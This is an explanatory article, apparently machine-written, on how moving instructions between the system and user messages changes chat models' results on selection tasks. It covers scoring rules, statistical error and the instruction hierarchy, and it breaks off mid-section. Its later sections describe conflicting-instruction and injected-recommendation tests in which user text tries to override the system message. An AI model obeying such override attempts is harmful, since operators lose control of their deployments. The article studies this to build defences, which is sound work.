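# How prompt structure affects the reliability of language models that pick one option from a list

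## How a selection task is put to a chat model and scored

A large language model is a program that continues text by taking in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing the next token, then the one after that. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. Many uses of chat models, and many of the tests researchers run on them, are selection tasks, in which the model must return exactly one option from a list.

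Multiple-choice exams are the clearest example of a selection task. In MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects, each row holds a question, four possible answers and the letter of the right one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers*, a guide to its open-source testing software Inspect, shows how the software shuffles the answers if the evaluator wishes, labels them A to D and puts the question to the model. Labelling tasks also require a model to choose from a list. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, had models read a film's plot and name its genre as comedy, action, drama or horror, while Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, had them tell human antibody sequences from mouse ones. A model also performs a selection task when it picks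 which software tool to call or judges another model's answer as correct or incorrect. Selection tasks are popular in testing largely because a program can mark thousands of replies once someone has fixed the right option for each item.

### From messages to one sequence of tokens

Software sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains instructions for the whole conversation, usually written by the developer or business deploying the model (Neumann, Pi and Singh, *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 2026). The user message contains the immediate request. Many developers train their models to prioritize the system message when the two conflict, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy. The assistant role is for the model's own replies, and another role is for results returned by tools. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) adds a pseudo-role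 for the older format, in which the prompt is a single block of text with no roles.

A chat model, like any other language model, continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses, so a chat template has to convert this list of messages into one sequence. The template takes the messages in order and puts a marker with the role's name before each one and, in most designs, a closing marker after it. At the end, it usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

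"System" and "user" are therefore markers in the text, and a model learns their meaning in training, from many examples in which the text after the system marker is usually a standing instruction and good replies comply with it. The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different markers, and either would do far worse with the other's. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists the markers for each model for this reason. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on its own format, called harmony, and warns that they will not work correctly without it. The difference between system and user text can be slight. In Claude 2.1, an early case, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that the system prompt was just whatever came before the first "Human:". Anthropic nevertheless promised that the model would follow that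 text more closely than later instructions.

Models also differ in which roles they have. Gemma 3 and earlier models in Google's open-weight family have no system role, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* directs developers to put system-level instructions in the first user message. Gemma 4 has a system role, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. The gpt-oss format puts the operator's instructions in a "developer" message between the system and user messages. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the Japanese model's developers considered putting instructions in the system role and the item in the user role, but chose to put instructions in the user role and the item in a separate role named "input".

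Some chat templates add a system message after the evaluator has written the prompt, which is easy to miss. The template for Dream-7B, printed in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), puts a line about being a helpful assistant before the user message. Qwen models have had no default system message since Qwen3. The common open-source test program lm-evaluation-harness applies a chat template only if the evaluator turns it on, according to the *Chat Templates* guide for the program. So "we sent only a user message" can describe at least three inputs: one with a system message added by the template, one with role markers but no system message, and one with no role markers.

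### One item in three formats

Suppose a shop wants a model to route customer messages to one of four teams. The item below is invented, and the right answer is Billing. In the instructional format, one user message states the task, the options and the required answer directly:

> Decide which team should handle the customer message. The teams are Billing, Deliveries, Returns and Technical Support. Reply with the name of one team and nothing else.
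>
> Customer message: You charged my card twice for one order, and the app shows only one payment.

The narrative format sets the same choice inside a scene, so that the answer is the next piece of the story:

> Dana had the morning shift on the support desk. Every message that came in went on to one of four teams: Billing, Deliveries, Returns or Technical Support. At ten past nine a new one appeared on the screen: "You charged my card twice for one order, and the app shows only one payment." Dana read it again, then forwarded it to the team called

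In the system-user format, the first paragraph of the instructional prompt becomes the system message and the line with the customer's complaint becomes the user message. With the template's marks described in words, the model receives this:

> (marker that opens the system message) Decide which team should handle the customer message. The teams are Billing, Deliveries, Returns and Technical Support. Reply with the name of one team and nothing else. (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the user message) Customer message: You charged my card twice for one order, and the app shows only one payment. (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the assistant's reply)

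After passing through the same template, the instructional prompt differs only slightly from the system-message version. It opens with the user mark instead of the system mark, and it lacks the pair of markers between instruction and item. This is close to a pure change of placement, meaning a change in where the instruction stands in the input while its wording stays the same. It is possible only because the invented prompt's wording works in both positions. An instruction that referred to "the message below" would need rewording for the system message, and the comparison would then mix a change of wording with a change of role.

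In real prompts, moving instructions from the user message to the system message can change other things too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends placing long documents above the instructions. An evaluator who does this in a single user message and then moves the instructions to the system message also reverses the order, since the system message usually comes first. In a working product, the system message may hold a company policy, rules about tone and tool definitions (Gemma 4 expects tool definitions there), which can put hundreds of words between the routing instruction and the customer's complaint. Some of this material may itself affect the answer. A system message written by the evaluator may also replace the template's default one. If a model has no system role, the instructions end up in the user message anyway, so the two versions may be almost identical.

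The story format changes more than the other two do. It adds a character and a setting, and drops the instruction to reply with one name and nothing else. It also ends mid-sentence, which would suit a model that simply continues text. For a chat model, though, the template closes the user message right after "the team called", and the reply starts as a new message. The model may supply only the missing word, continue the scene for a page, or comment on the story. Evaluators can avoid this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the assistant's reply themselves and letting the model continue from there. Not every model permits this. Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled replies with its Claude 4.6 models.

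Developers' advice does not treat any one of these formats as standard. An earlier guide from Anthropic recommended using the system message only for the model's role (such as "you are a support agent") and putting task-specific instructions in the user message. The system-user prompt above and Rouzegar and Makrehchi's system-and-user design do the opposite.

### Scoring the replies

A reply is valid if it names exactly one listed option in the required form, whether or not that option is right. The valid-answer rate is the share of replies that are valid. "Billing" and "Returns" are both valid, though "Returns" is wrong. "Payments" is invalid because no such team is on the list, and "Billing or Technical Support" is invalid because it names two teams. "This should go to Billing." is harder to classify because the choice is clear but the reply breaks the instruction to give only the name.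 Rouzegar and Makrehchi use two measures for such cases. Under their "structural accuracy", which is close to a valid-answer rate, a reply such as "D: state park" counts as a failure if the prompt asked for a bare letter, but they still extract the D and mark it as right or wrong.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, but it depends on how invalid replies are treated. Suppose the shop tries 100 messages and gets 90 valid replies, of which 72 name the right team. Accuracy is 72% (72/100) if invalid replies count as wrong and 80% (72/90) if they are excluded. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect by default marks a reply that breaks the requested format as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. Fung and colleagues instead gave the label 0 to any reply that matched none of their rules for the other labels. If the shop similarly assigned its ten invalid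 replies to one default team, and the four teams were equally common as the right answers for those messages, two or three would be correct by chance and accuracy would be 74% or 75%.

The choice of rule can create or remove an apparent effect of the prompt. Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt, and now all 100 replies are valid and 80 are correct.

| | First prompt | Rewritten prompt | Difference |
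|---|---|---|---|
| Valid replies out of 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct replies | 72 | 80 | 8 |
| Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| Accuracy among valid replies | 80% | 80% | none |

The 8-point difference matters to a shop that needs every message to reach a team, but it may only reflect the form of the replies if the question is whether the model can tell a billing problem from a delivery problem. The 80% accuracy among valid replies could also be misleading, since the model might have failed to give a usable answer precisely on the hard messages. If all ten invalid replies had been valid and the other ninety had stayed the same, the first prompt's accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 82%.

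Evaluators can avoid some of this by constraining the output. For classification, Anthropic recommends giving the model a tool whose input field accepts only the valid labels, or using a feature that holds the reply to a fixed structure. Other evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, or ask a second model to read the reply. The second model can fail too, and Inspect treats those failures differently, leaving items with unreadable verdicts out of the denominator.

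Any accuracy figure needs a chance level beside it, the score guessing would earn. With four teams, random guessing gets 25% on average. Naming the same team every time also gets 25% if the messages are evenly divided among the teams. But if 70 of the 100 messages belong to Billing, a model that always answers "Billing" scores 70% without using the content of the messages.

The F1 score partly corrects for such imbalance. For a single option, it is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of "Billing" replies that were right) and recall R (the share of Billing messages that got that reply), so F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If 25 messages belong to Billing and the model outputs "Billing" 30 times, 20 of them correctly, then P is 0.67, R is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Averaging the F1 scores of all options with equal weight gives the macro-averaged F1, which Fung and colleagues report for their task with more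 than two classes. The model that always outputs "Billing" would get only about 0.21 on that measure, despite its 70% accuracy. F1 has a different meaning in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*, where it measures the word overlap between a short free-text answer and the reference answer.

Researchers often compare prompts by reporting the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst scores one model gets on one task across a set of prompts. If the routing model scored 72% in the instructional format, 61% in the narrative format and 76% in the system-user format (again invented figures), its spread would be 15 points. Adding prompts to the set can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over three prompts is hard to compare with one over a hundred. The spread can also be zero when answers change. A new prompt might turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right,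 which would leave the score the same although twenty of the hundred messages went to a different team. Prompt sensitivity is a broader term that covers changes in the answers as well as in the score.

### Capability and measured score

In the words of the UK AI Security Institute, a scorer produces "a verdict about the model's capability on the task". The scorer bases this verdict only on the text that one model returned to one prompt, under one rule for reading answers. A capability is what the model can do given a suitable prompt and settings. The measured score may understate it, as when a model picks the right team but wraps the name in a sentence the scoring program cannot read. The score may also overstate it, through lucky guesses or because the right option is in a position the model tends to choose.

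Elicitation is the choice of prompt, tools and settings an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. Weak elicitation understates the model's ability. In the routing example, a better instruction about the form of the reply might raise the score with no change to the model. Trying fifty prompts and reporting the best score can overstate the model's ability, because the winning prompt may lead partly because it happens to suit the hundred messages in the test.

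## Experiments that move the same instructions between the system and user messages

An evaluator can test placement by running a task twice, once with an instruction in the system message and once with the same text in the user message, and comparing the scores. Few published experiments do this on a selection task with recent models. Lin (2026) did so in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* after finding in practice that a classifier kept putting short keyword inputs into a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the category's definition did not help, but moving the same definition to the system message did.

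The definition had been in the output schema. Many developers have a model return its answer as structured data, and they send it a schema that lists the required fields. Each field can include a short description, so the schema is a third place to put an instruction.

### Nonsense labels and ten model configurations

Lin asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument: a conclusion then a reason, a reason then a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, or a reason with the conclusion left unstated. Each category had twelve messages and a nonsense label (tomil, varek, selmo or drava), so that models could not guess the category's meaning from its label. Ordinary labels would have made the test much less informative. Lin found that leading models scored near 100% on many familiar classification tasks wherever the definitions were placed, because they could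 infer the categories without them.

The test covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four of them ran both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out its working before it answers. Every condition used the same schema fields and definitions, and only the location of the definitions changed. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Model | Reasoning | No definitions | Schema | System message | User message | System minus user |
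|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 45.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 27.5 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | +22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 25.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 20.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 25.0 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | −6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 31.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | +5.4 |
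| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 33.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 27.1 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | +3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 24.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | +0.8 |

Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the labels offered few clues to their meanings. GPT-4.1 was the exception at 46%. In the run that Lin examined, it used only two of the four labels, which limited it to 24 correct answers, and it got 21. It could apparently tell those two kinds of message apart and, by chance, matched each to the correct nonsense word.

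GPT-5.4 without reasoning reached 91% accuracy with the definitions in the system message and 68% with the same definitions in the user message. GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. Lin's discussion concentrates on the schema, where these two models scored 11 to 13 points lower than with the system message, but they did even worse with the definitions in the user message. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the user message (59%) than with the system message (53%). GPT-5.5 got every message right in all three placements, and so did GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Because of this ceiling effect, their scores can't show whether placement still has any influence.

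Lin also varied the position and format of the definitions within the system message. Filler text that pushed them to the start or the end made little difference to GPT-5.4 without reasoning (94% and 90% accuracy). Writing them as a block of JSON, the notation that schemas use, reduced its accuracy by 12.5 points to 79%. Moving them to the schema reduced it by a similar amount, 11.25 points, although Lin calls such formatting effects minor next to the difference between prompt and schema. Some of the schema's disadvantage may therefore come from the notation. GPT-4.1 lost about 7 points with the JSON block and 12.5 with the schema.

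### How much of the 23-point gap could be chance

Forty-eight messages are not many. If a model would get a share p of all messages of this kind right, its score on n randomly drawn messages has a binomial standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far the sample score typically falls from p. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning:

- System message: √(0.9125 × 0.0875 / 48) = 0.041, or 4.1 points.
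- User message: √(0.6833 × 0.3167 / 48) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

If the two conditions were independent, the standard error of the 22.9-point gap would be √(4.1² + 6.7²), or about 7.9 points. The gap would then be 2.9 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly 8 to 38 points. So GPT-5.4 very probably does worse on messages of this kind when the definitions are in the user message, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

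The five runs do not help much here. They produced 240 replies per condition, and it is tempting to put n = 240 into the formula, which would cut the standard error of the gap to 3.5 points and make the result look overwhelming. But the 240 replies concern only 48 messages. When an evaluator runs each of n messages k times, the variance of the average score is

(V_items + V_runs / k) / n

where V_items is the variance between messages, some being harder than others, and V_runs is the variance between runs on the same message. More runs reduce only the V_runs part, and in this case it was tiny to begin with. Lin's figures for the system-message condition imply that four runs had 44 right answers and one had 43. It is like having a pupil sit the same exam five times. The marks show how steady the pupil is, but say little about how the pupil would do on other questions.

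Lin reports both run-to-run and binomial error, and compares conditions using the run-to-run error, which is 0.4 points for the system message and 1.2 for the user message. This is the right choice for the narrow question of whether the gap would reappear on these 48 messages, and it almost certainly would. The binomial error matters more for predicting results on other messages.

The two conditions used the same messages, so they are not independent, and the standard error of the gap depends on how many answers changed. In a typical run, GPT-5.4 got 44 of the 48 messages right with the definitions in the system message and 33 with them in the user message. If b is the number it got right only in the system condition and c the number it got right only in the user condition, then b − c = 11, and the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n = 48. Since only four messages were wrong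 in the system condition, c cannot exceed 4. The standard error is 6.1 points with c = 0 and 8.5 with c = 4, so the gap is between 2.7 and 3.8 standard errors, and "roughly three" is a fair summary.

The other gaps in the table are much less certain. If the conditions are again treated as independent, GPT-4.1's 15-point gap is about two standard errors, and Haiku's reversal is 0.6 standard errors, well within chance. The schema results that Lin emphasizes, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, are about 1.6 or 1.7 standard errors. GPT-5.4's gap is also the largest of ten, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. The evidence for a system-message advantage is therefore good for one configuration, suggestive for a second and weak for the rest.

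### Wrong definitions and a field for reasoning

In a second experiment, Lin kept the correct definitions in the system message but gave each label in the schema another label's definition. A model that ignored the schema would stay as accurate as before, while one that followed it completely would get every message wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly applying the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, or 76% with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 18 points without reasoning and 20 with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 without reasoning and 5 with it.

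With consistent instructions, placement appeared to make no difference to GPT-5.5, but a faulty schema made about a quarter of its answers wrong. Its near-ceiling accuracy had hidden this sensitivity to the schema. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning had gained less from correct definitions in the schema, and wrong ones barely affected them (GPT-4.1 lost 3 points and GPT-5.4 gained 2.5). Both findings are consistent with schema text having less influence on these two models. Lin acknowledges that a complete swap of definitions is an extreme case. A slightly outdated description might do far less harm.

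The third experiment left the definitions in the schema and added a required field for free-text reasoning before the label field. The order matters because anything the model has already written can influence the label.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Schema only | With reasoning field | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 77.1% | 97.9% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.0% | 100% | 20.0 |
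| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 53.8% | 77.5% | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 82.9% | 97.5% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% | 17.5 |

All five configurations did better than they had with the definitions in the system message and no such field. For a developer who wants accurate labels, adding the field looks more useful than moving the definitions. Lin did not report results for the field combined with definitions in the system or user message, so the experiment cannot show whether the field would also close the gap between those two placements. GPT-5.4's perfect scores in its reasoning mode suggest that it might.

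Sonnet's own reasoning mode did not raise its score, but the extra field did. Lin concludes that the structure of the schema helps, not just the additional computation. It is also possible that Sonnet wrote very little about such short messages when left to decide how much to reason.

These results all come from one small task with one label per message. When Lin asked models to fill several fields at once, the placement of the instructions had no reliable effect.

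### Accuracy and valid answers in older models

Earlier experiments covered more tasks, but the models are now old. In *Column Type Annotation using ChatGPT* (2023), gpt-3.5-turbo labelled the columns of tables, and it did better in all cases with the task description and instructions in system messages. Rouzegar and Makrehchi tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two small Llama 2 chat models in 2025, using five layouts:

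- the instruction and the item in one user message
- the instruction in the system message and the item in the user message
- the instruction, three worked examples and the item in one user message
- the instruction in the system message, with the examples and the item in the user message
- the instruction in the system message, with the examples written as earlier turns of the conversation, each answer appearing as the assistant's own reply

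The two layouts without examples test almost nothing but placement, because their instructions are identical except for a colon that becomes a full stop. The table shows the GPT results for both layouts. "Valid" means structural accuracy, which does not affect the F1 scores as long as a program can extract the answer.

| Model | Test | F1, user only | F1, system and user | Valid, user only | Valid, system and user |
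|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 68 | 68 | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | ARC (science questions) | 76 | 80 | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film genres | 76 | 79 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film reviews | 94 | 93 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | CommonsenseQA | 77 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | ARC (science questions) | 96 | 96 | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Film genres | 80 | 81 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Film reviews | 95 | 95 | 100% | 100% |

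With the Llama models included, the system message raised F1 in eight of sixteen comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in six. No difference exceeded 4 points. The paper does not state how many items each test contained, so readers cannot tell whether these differences are larger than chance would produce.

GPT-3.5's results on ARC show why an evaluator needs to measure both F1 and the share of valid answers. Moving the instruction to the system message raised F1 from 76 to 80 but cut the share of valid answers from 73% to 39%. The model chose the right option slightly more often, but it added extra words to its choice far more often. If every reply in the wrong form counted as wrong, the result would reverse, with accuracy at most 39% with the system message and at least 49% with the user message alone. The 49% figure treats F1 as roughly equal to accuracy, because if 76%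 of replies are right and 73% are valid, at least 49% must be both. On CommonsenseQA, the same move more than doubled GPT-3.5's valid answers and did not change F1. The extraction program could also record the wrong answer, and in one published example it recorded A when the model had answered C.

Presenting the examples as earlier turns had the largest effect on answer format. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the larger Llama model's share of valid answers from 0% to 99%, but the model's F1 score was 28, compared with 36 for the system message and no examples. This changes the prompt much more than moving an instruction does, because it adds several correctly formatted replies that appear to be the model's own.

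The largest drop in the study occurred with three examples in the user message, when moving the instruction to the system message cut GPT-3.5's F1 on film reviews from 93 to 67, although every answer was valid. GPT-4o lost 4 points in the same comparison. The large drop has no obvious explanation, but it may depend on the particular reviews used as examples, since Rouzegar and Makrehchi drew only three per dataset, at random.

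#### Unrequested reasoning on mathematics problems

Rouzegar and Makrehchi also gave the models mathematics problems from the MATH dataset with five answer options, and here the system message seemed to help GPT-3.5 a great deal. They tried four versions of the instruction. The basic and specialized versions both required a single letter and nothing else, and the specialized one told the model more explicitly to solve the problem. Another version asked for an explanation after the letter, and the last asked for reasoning before it. These are GPT-3.5's F1 scores without examples:

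| Instruction | User only | System and user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, letter only | 24 | 38 | 14 |
| Specialized, letter only | 31 | 53 | 22 |
| Letter, then explanation | 44 | 47 | 3 |
| Reasoning, then letter | 47 | 51 | 4 |

Moving the specialized instruction to the system message raised GPT-3.5's F1 by 22 points but reduced valid answers, those giving only a letter, from 27% to zero. Rouzegar and Makrehchi read the replies and found that the better-performing ones often contained explanations and reasoning. A model that writes out the steps of a hard problem can use them to choose the letter, instead of having to choose it immediately. GPT-3.5's score therefore appears to have risen partly because its replies included the reasoning it was instructed to leave out.

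The last row of the table supports this. When both prompts asked for reasoning first, the advantage of the system message shrank to 4 points. Reasoning may not account for exactly the other 18 points, because the instructions also differ in wording. The valid-answer rate is also weak evidence of how often the model reasoned in the basic version, where only 3% of replies were valid in either layout, because a reply can break the required form without containing any reasoning. Even so, a placement experiment on a hard problem should control how much the model writes before it answers. GPT-4o depended less on the layout, gaining 3 points from the system message with the specialized instruction and 1 point when it reasoned first.

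### Placement on other kinds of task

Experiments on tasks other than choosing an option give some idea of how much placement effects vary. In Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale*, five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include, words to avoid and the number of paragraphs. A program checked whether the essays followed each rule. The rules were either in the system message or at the start of the user message, before the essay task. When they were in the user message, the system message was empty.

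Moving 160 rules from the system message to the user message helped some models and hurt others, even within the Qwen family. The share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a smaller Qwen model. The move made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

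Some of these differences are less certain than they look. At 160 rules, there were 80 essays per placement, and Eliav's confidence intervals could separate a difference as small as 1.8 points only by treating each rule check as a separate observation. But checks on the same essay are not independent. The Gemini result may also reflect a different problem, since that model often returned fragments of its own checking instead of an essay when many rules were set out as prose or as a table.

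In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. As the agent works, their system writes new guidelines for it based on its mistakes and successes. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research and other tools, the agent solved 46.1% with the guidelines in the system message and 41.2% with them in the user message. Splitting the guidelines between the two gave 35.8%, only slightly above the 32.7% with no guidelines.

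Pei and colleagues suggest that an agent treats guidelines in the system message as background, but follows those in the user message too literally and stops too early. The agent did make fewer errors with guidelines in the user message (1,000 against 1,461) and ran out of steps less often. But the difference in success is eight tasks out of 165, or about 0.9 standard errors if the conditions are independent. The text of the guidelines also differed because the system wrote them during each run, making 1,379 updates when they were in the system message and 1,648 when they were in the user message. Placement may have changed the guidelines' content as well as how the agent used them.

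Prompt wording is the main difficulty with *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, then had the models describe other groups and rank four cases by priority, for example for an organ transplant. The descriptions varied more with the user's identity when it was given in the system message rather than the user message. The average range of negative sentiment across audiences differed between the two placements by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. Every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku also moved further from its usual ranking when the identity was in the system message.

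The user-message version, however, contained only a statement such as "I am a Christian", while the system-message version said that the model was talking to a Christian and told it to answer in a way true to that identity. That instruction could easily make the descriptions more partisan in either position, so the results do not show how much of the difference comes from the system role. They still matter to anyone auditing a product, because they show that two realistic ways of telling a model about its user can lead to very different answers.

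The evidence on judging other models' answers comes from Orq, a company that sells evaluation tools. Martyr's *Does System Prompt Placement Matter for LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports tests that Orq ran in February 2026 on ten models with five arrangements of the prompt. Only 3 of 34 comparisons reached statistical significance, and problems with reading the replies explained two of those. The results count against a gap as large as GPT-5.4's in Lin's experiment, but with about 100 examples per arrangement, the tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than 15 points.

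### What a pure placement experiment can isolate

A pure placement experiment changes only the role markers around the instruction. If the scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the markers caused the difference for the model, chat template and instruction tested. The experiment cannot show which score is closer to what the model can do. A zero difference also doesn't prove that the model treats the roles alike, as the drop in GPT-5.5's score under a faulty schema shows.

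Most comparisons of system and user messages also change the instruction's position. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured the two effects separately, using Qwen3.5-27B and multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly. Ni inserted a paragraph recommending a wrong option at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or after the answer options. Moving the paragraph from the end of the system message to the top of the user message changes its role but not its position relative to the question. This move raised the error rate by 3.4 points when the paragraph only named the wrong option, and by 5.6 points when it also argued for that option.

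Position had a much larger effect. Moving the paragraph from the top of the user message to just after the options raised errors by 7.8 points when it was a bare recommendation and lowered them by 27.3 points when it included an argument. Someone who compared a system message with a note at the end of the user message would mostly have measured position, and would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the text. The experiment gave misleading advice to a single model, and ordinary task instructions may behave differently, but the result is a reason to check exactly where the text stood in any placement experiment.

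Rouzegar and Makrehchi put the instruction before the item in both of their layouts without examples, and Eliav put the rules before the essay task. Lin does not say whether the definitions in the user message came before or after the workplace message, so position might account for part of GPT-5.4's 23 points. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compared four positions for worked examples across ten open models and eight tasks. Accuracy was higher and answers were more stable with the examples in the system message than in the user message. The system message comes first, so this advantage could also come from the examples appearing earlier rather than from the message's role.

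The distance between the instruction and the input is harder to control. If a long returns policy follows the routing instruction in the shop's system message, moving the instruction to the user message also brings it closer to the customer's complaint. Tool definitions can cause a similar problem. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, compared a real system message with the same labelled text in a user message, but the chat templates put the tool definitions beside the instruction in one case and before it in the other.

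To separate these influences, the shop could leave the policy where it is and compare the instruction at the end of the system message with the same instruction at the start of the user message. It could then keep the role fixed and vary the amount of text between the instruction and the complaint. Lin's filler test did something similar within the system message, with small and inconsistent results. Putting the definitions at the start instead of the end raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.

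Such a comparison needs many more items than most of these experiments used. If the true effect of the role is 5 points, similar to what Ni found, and accuracy is around 80%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. This assumes the conditions are independent. Using the same items in both conditions and counting the answers that change would reduce that number. The size of the reduction depends on how often the model changes its answer.

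## Experiments in which instructions conflict

Evaluators can also study placement by giving a model two conflicting instructions. Suppose the instruction in the shop's system message is to send double charges to Billing, and the one in the user message is to send them to Returns. A reply of "Returns" suggests that the user message had more influence. Such conflicts can reveal an influence that is hard to see when scores are near perfect, as Lin's swapped schema definitions did for GPT-5.5.

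A single reply to conflicting instructions is weak evidence of which message the model follows, because the model may prefer one option anyway. For example, it may choose Billing for a double charge because Billing is the natural team, whichever message asks for it. Experimenters therefore run each conflict twice, swapping which message asks for which option. A model that always chose Billing would then follow the system message half the time, and its preference would cancel out. Such preferences can be strong. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put contradictory rules in one user message and found that all six models favoured lowercase over capital letters, and at least ten sentences over fewer than five.

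### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from users or websites. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's earlier outputs, and finally tool results.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the instructions are compatible and the model should follow both. If the user instead tells it to become a gardening helper, the model should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot ignore it.

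Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, they split compound requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For the conflicting examples, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

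The trained model resisted conflicting instructions better than a comparison model on every main test, by up to 63%, and did about as well on general benchmarks. It followed compatible instructions almost as often, except on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. Describing the ranking in a system message instead of training the model on it worked much less well.

Wallace and colleagues' guidance on processing a given text, for example translating or summarizing it, applies directly to selection tasks. They hold that nothing in the text should count as an instruction. They advise developers to put the task in the system message and the text in the user message, as in the system-user format, and their training examples use that layout.

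Developers have since extended the training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini on a newer dataset, IH-Challenge, raised its average on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Bolliger and Jäger (2026) use five levels of priority in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and requires a larger margin between the two when the conflicting instructions are further apart in the ranking.

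Models from 2024 often failed to prioritize the system message over the user message in tests. Geng and colleagues combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as answering in English or in French. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message contained one rule and the user message the opposite one, they followed the system's rule only 10% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of the time on average. They did much better when the prompt labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which took priority. With that guidance in the user message, Llama-3.1-70B followed the preferred rule in 80% of cases, compared with 14% when only the system role marked it. The low scores do not show that the system role itself is weak, because the system's rule also came first and the user's rule was in the same message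 as the task.

### Separating position, role and label

A system message usually comes earlier than a user message, has a different role marker, and often reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava varied these three features separately. They built 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, the task is to produce a coverage report for a billing library, and each instruction names a different tool for measuring coverage.

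The scenarios cover which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format output, in what order to take three steps, and whether to carry out or decline an action. Most resemble selection tasks, and a program scores all of them. The researchers tried to make the options equally reasonable. For example, all the tools in a scenario do the same thing, so a model has no practical reason to prefer one.

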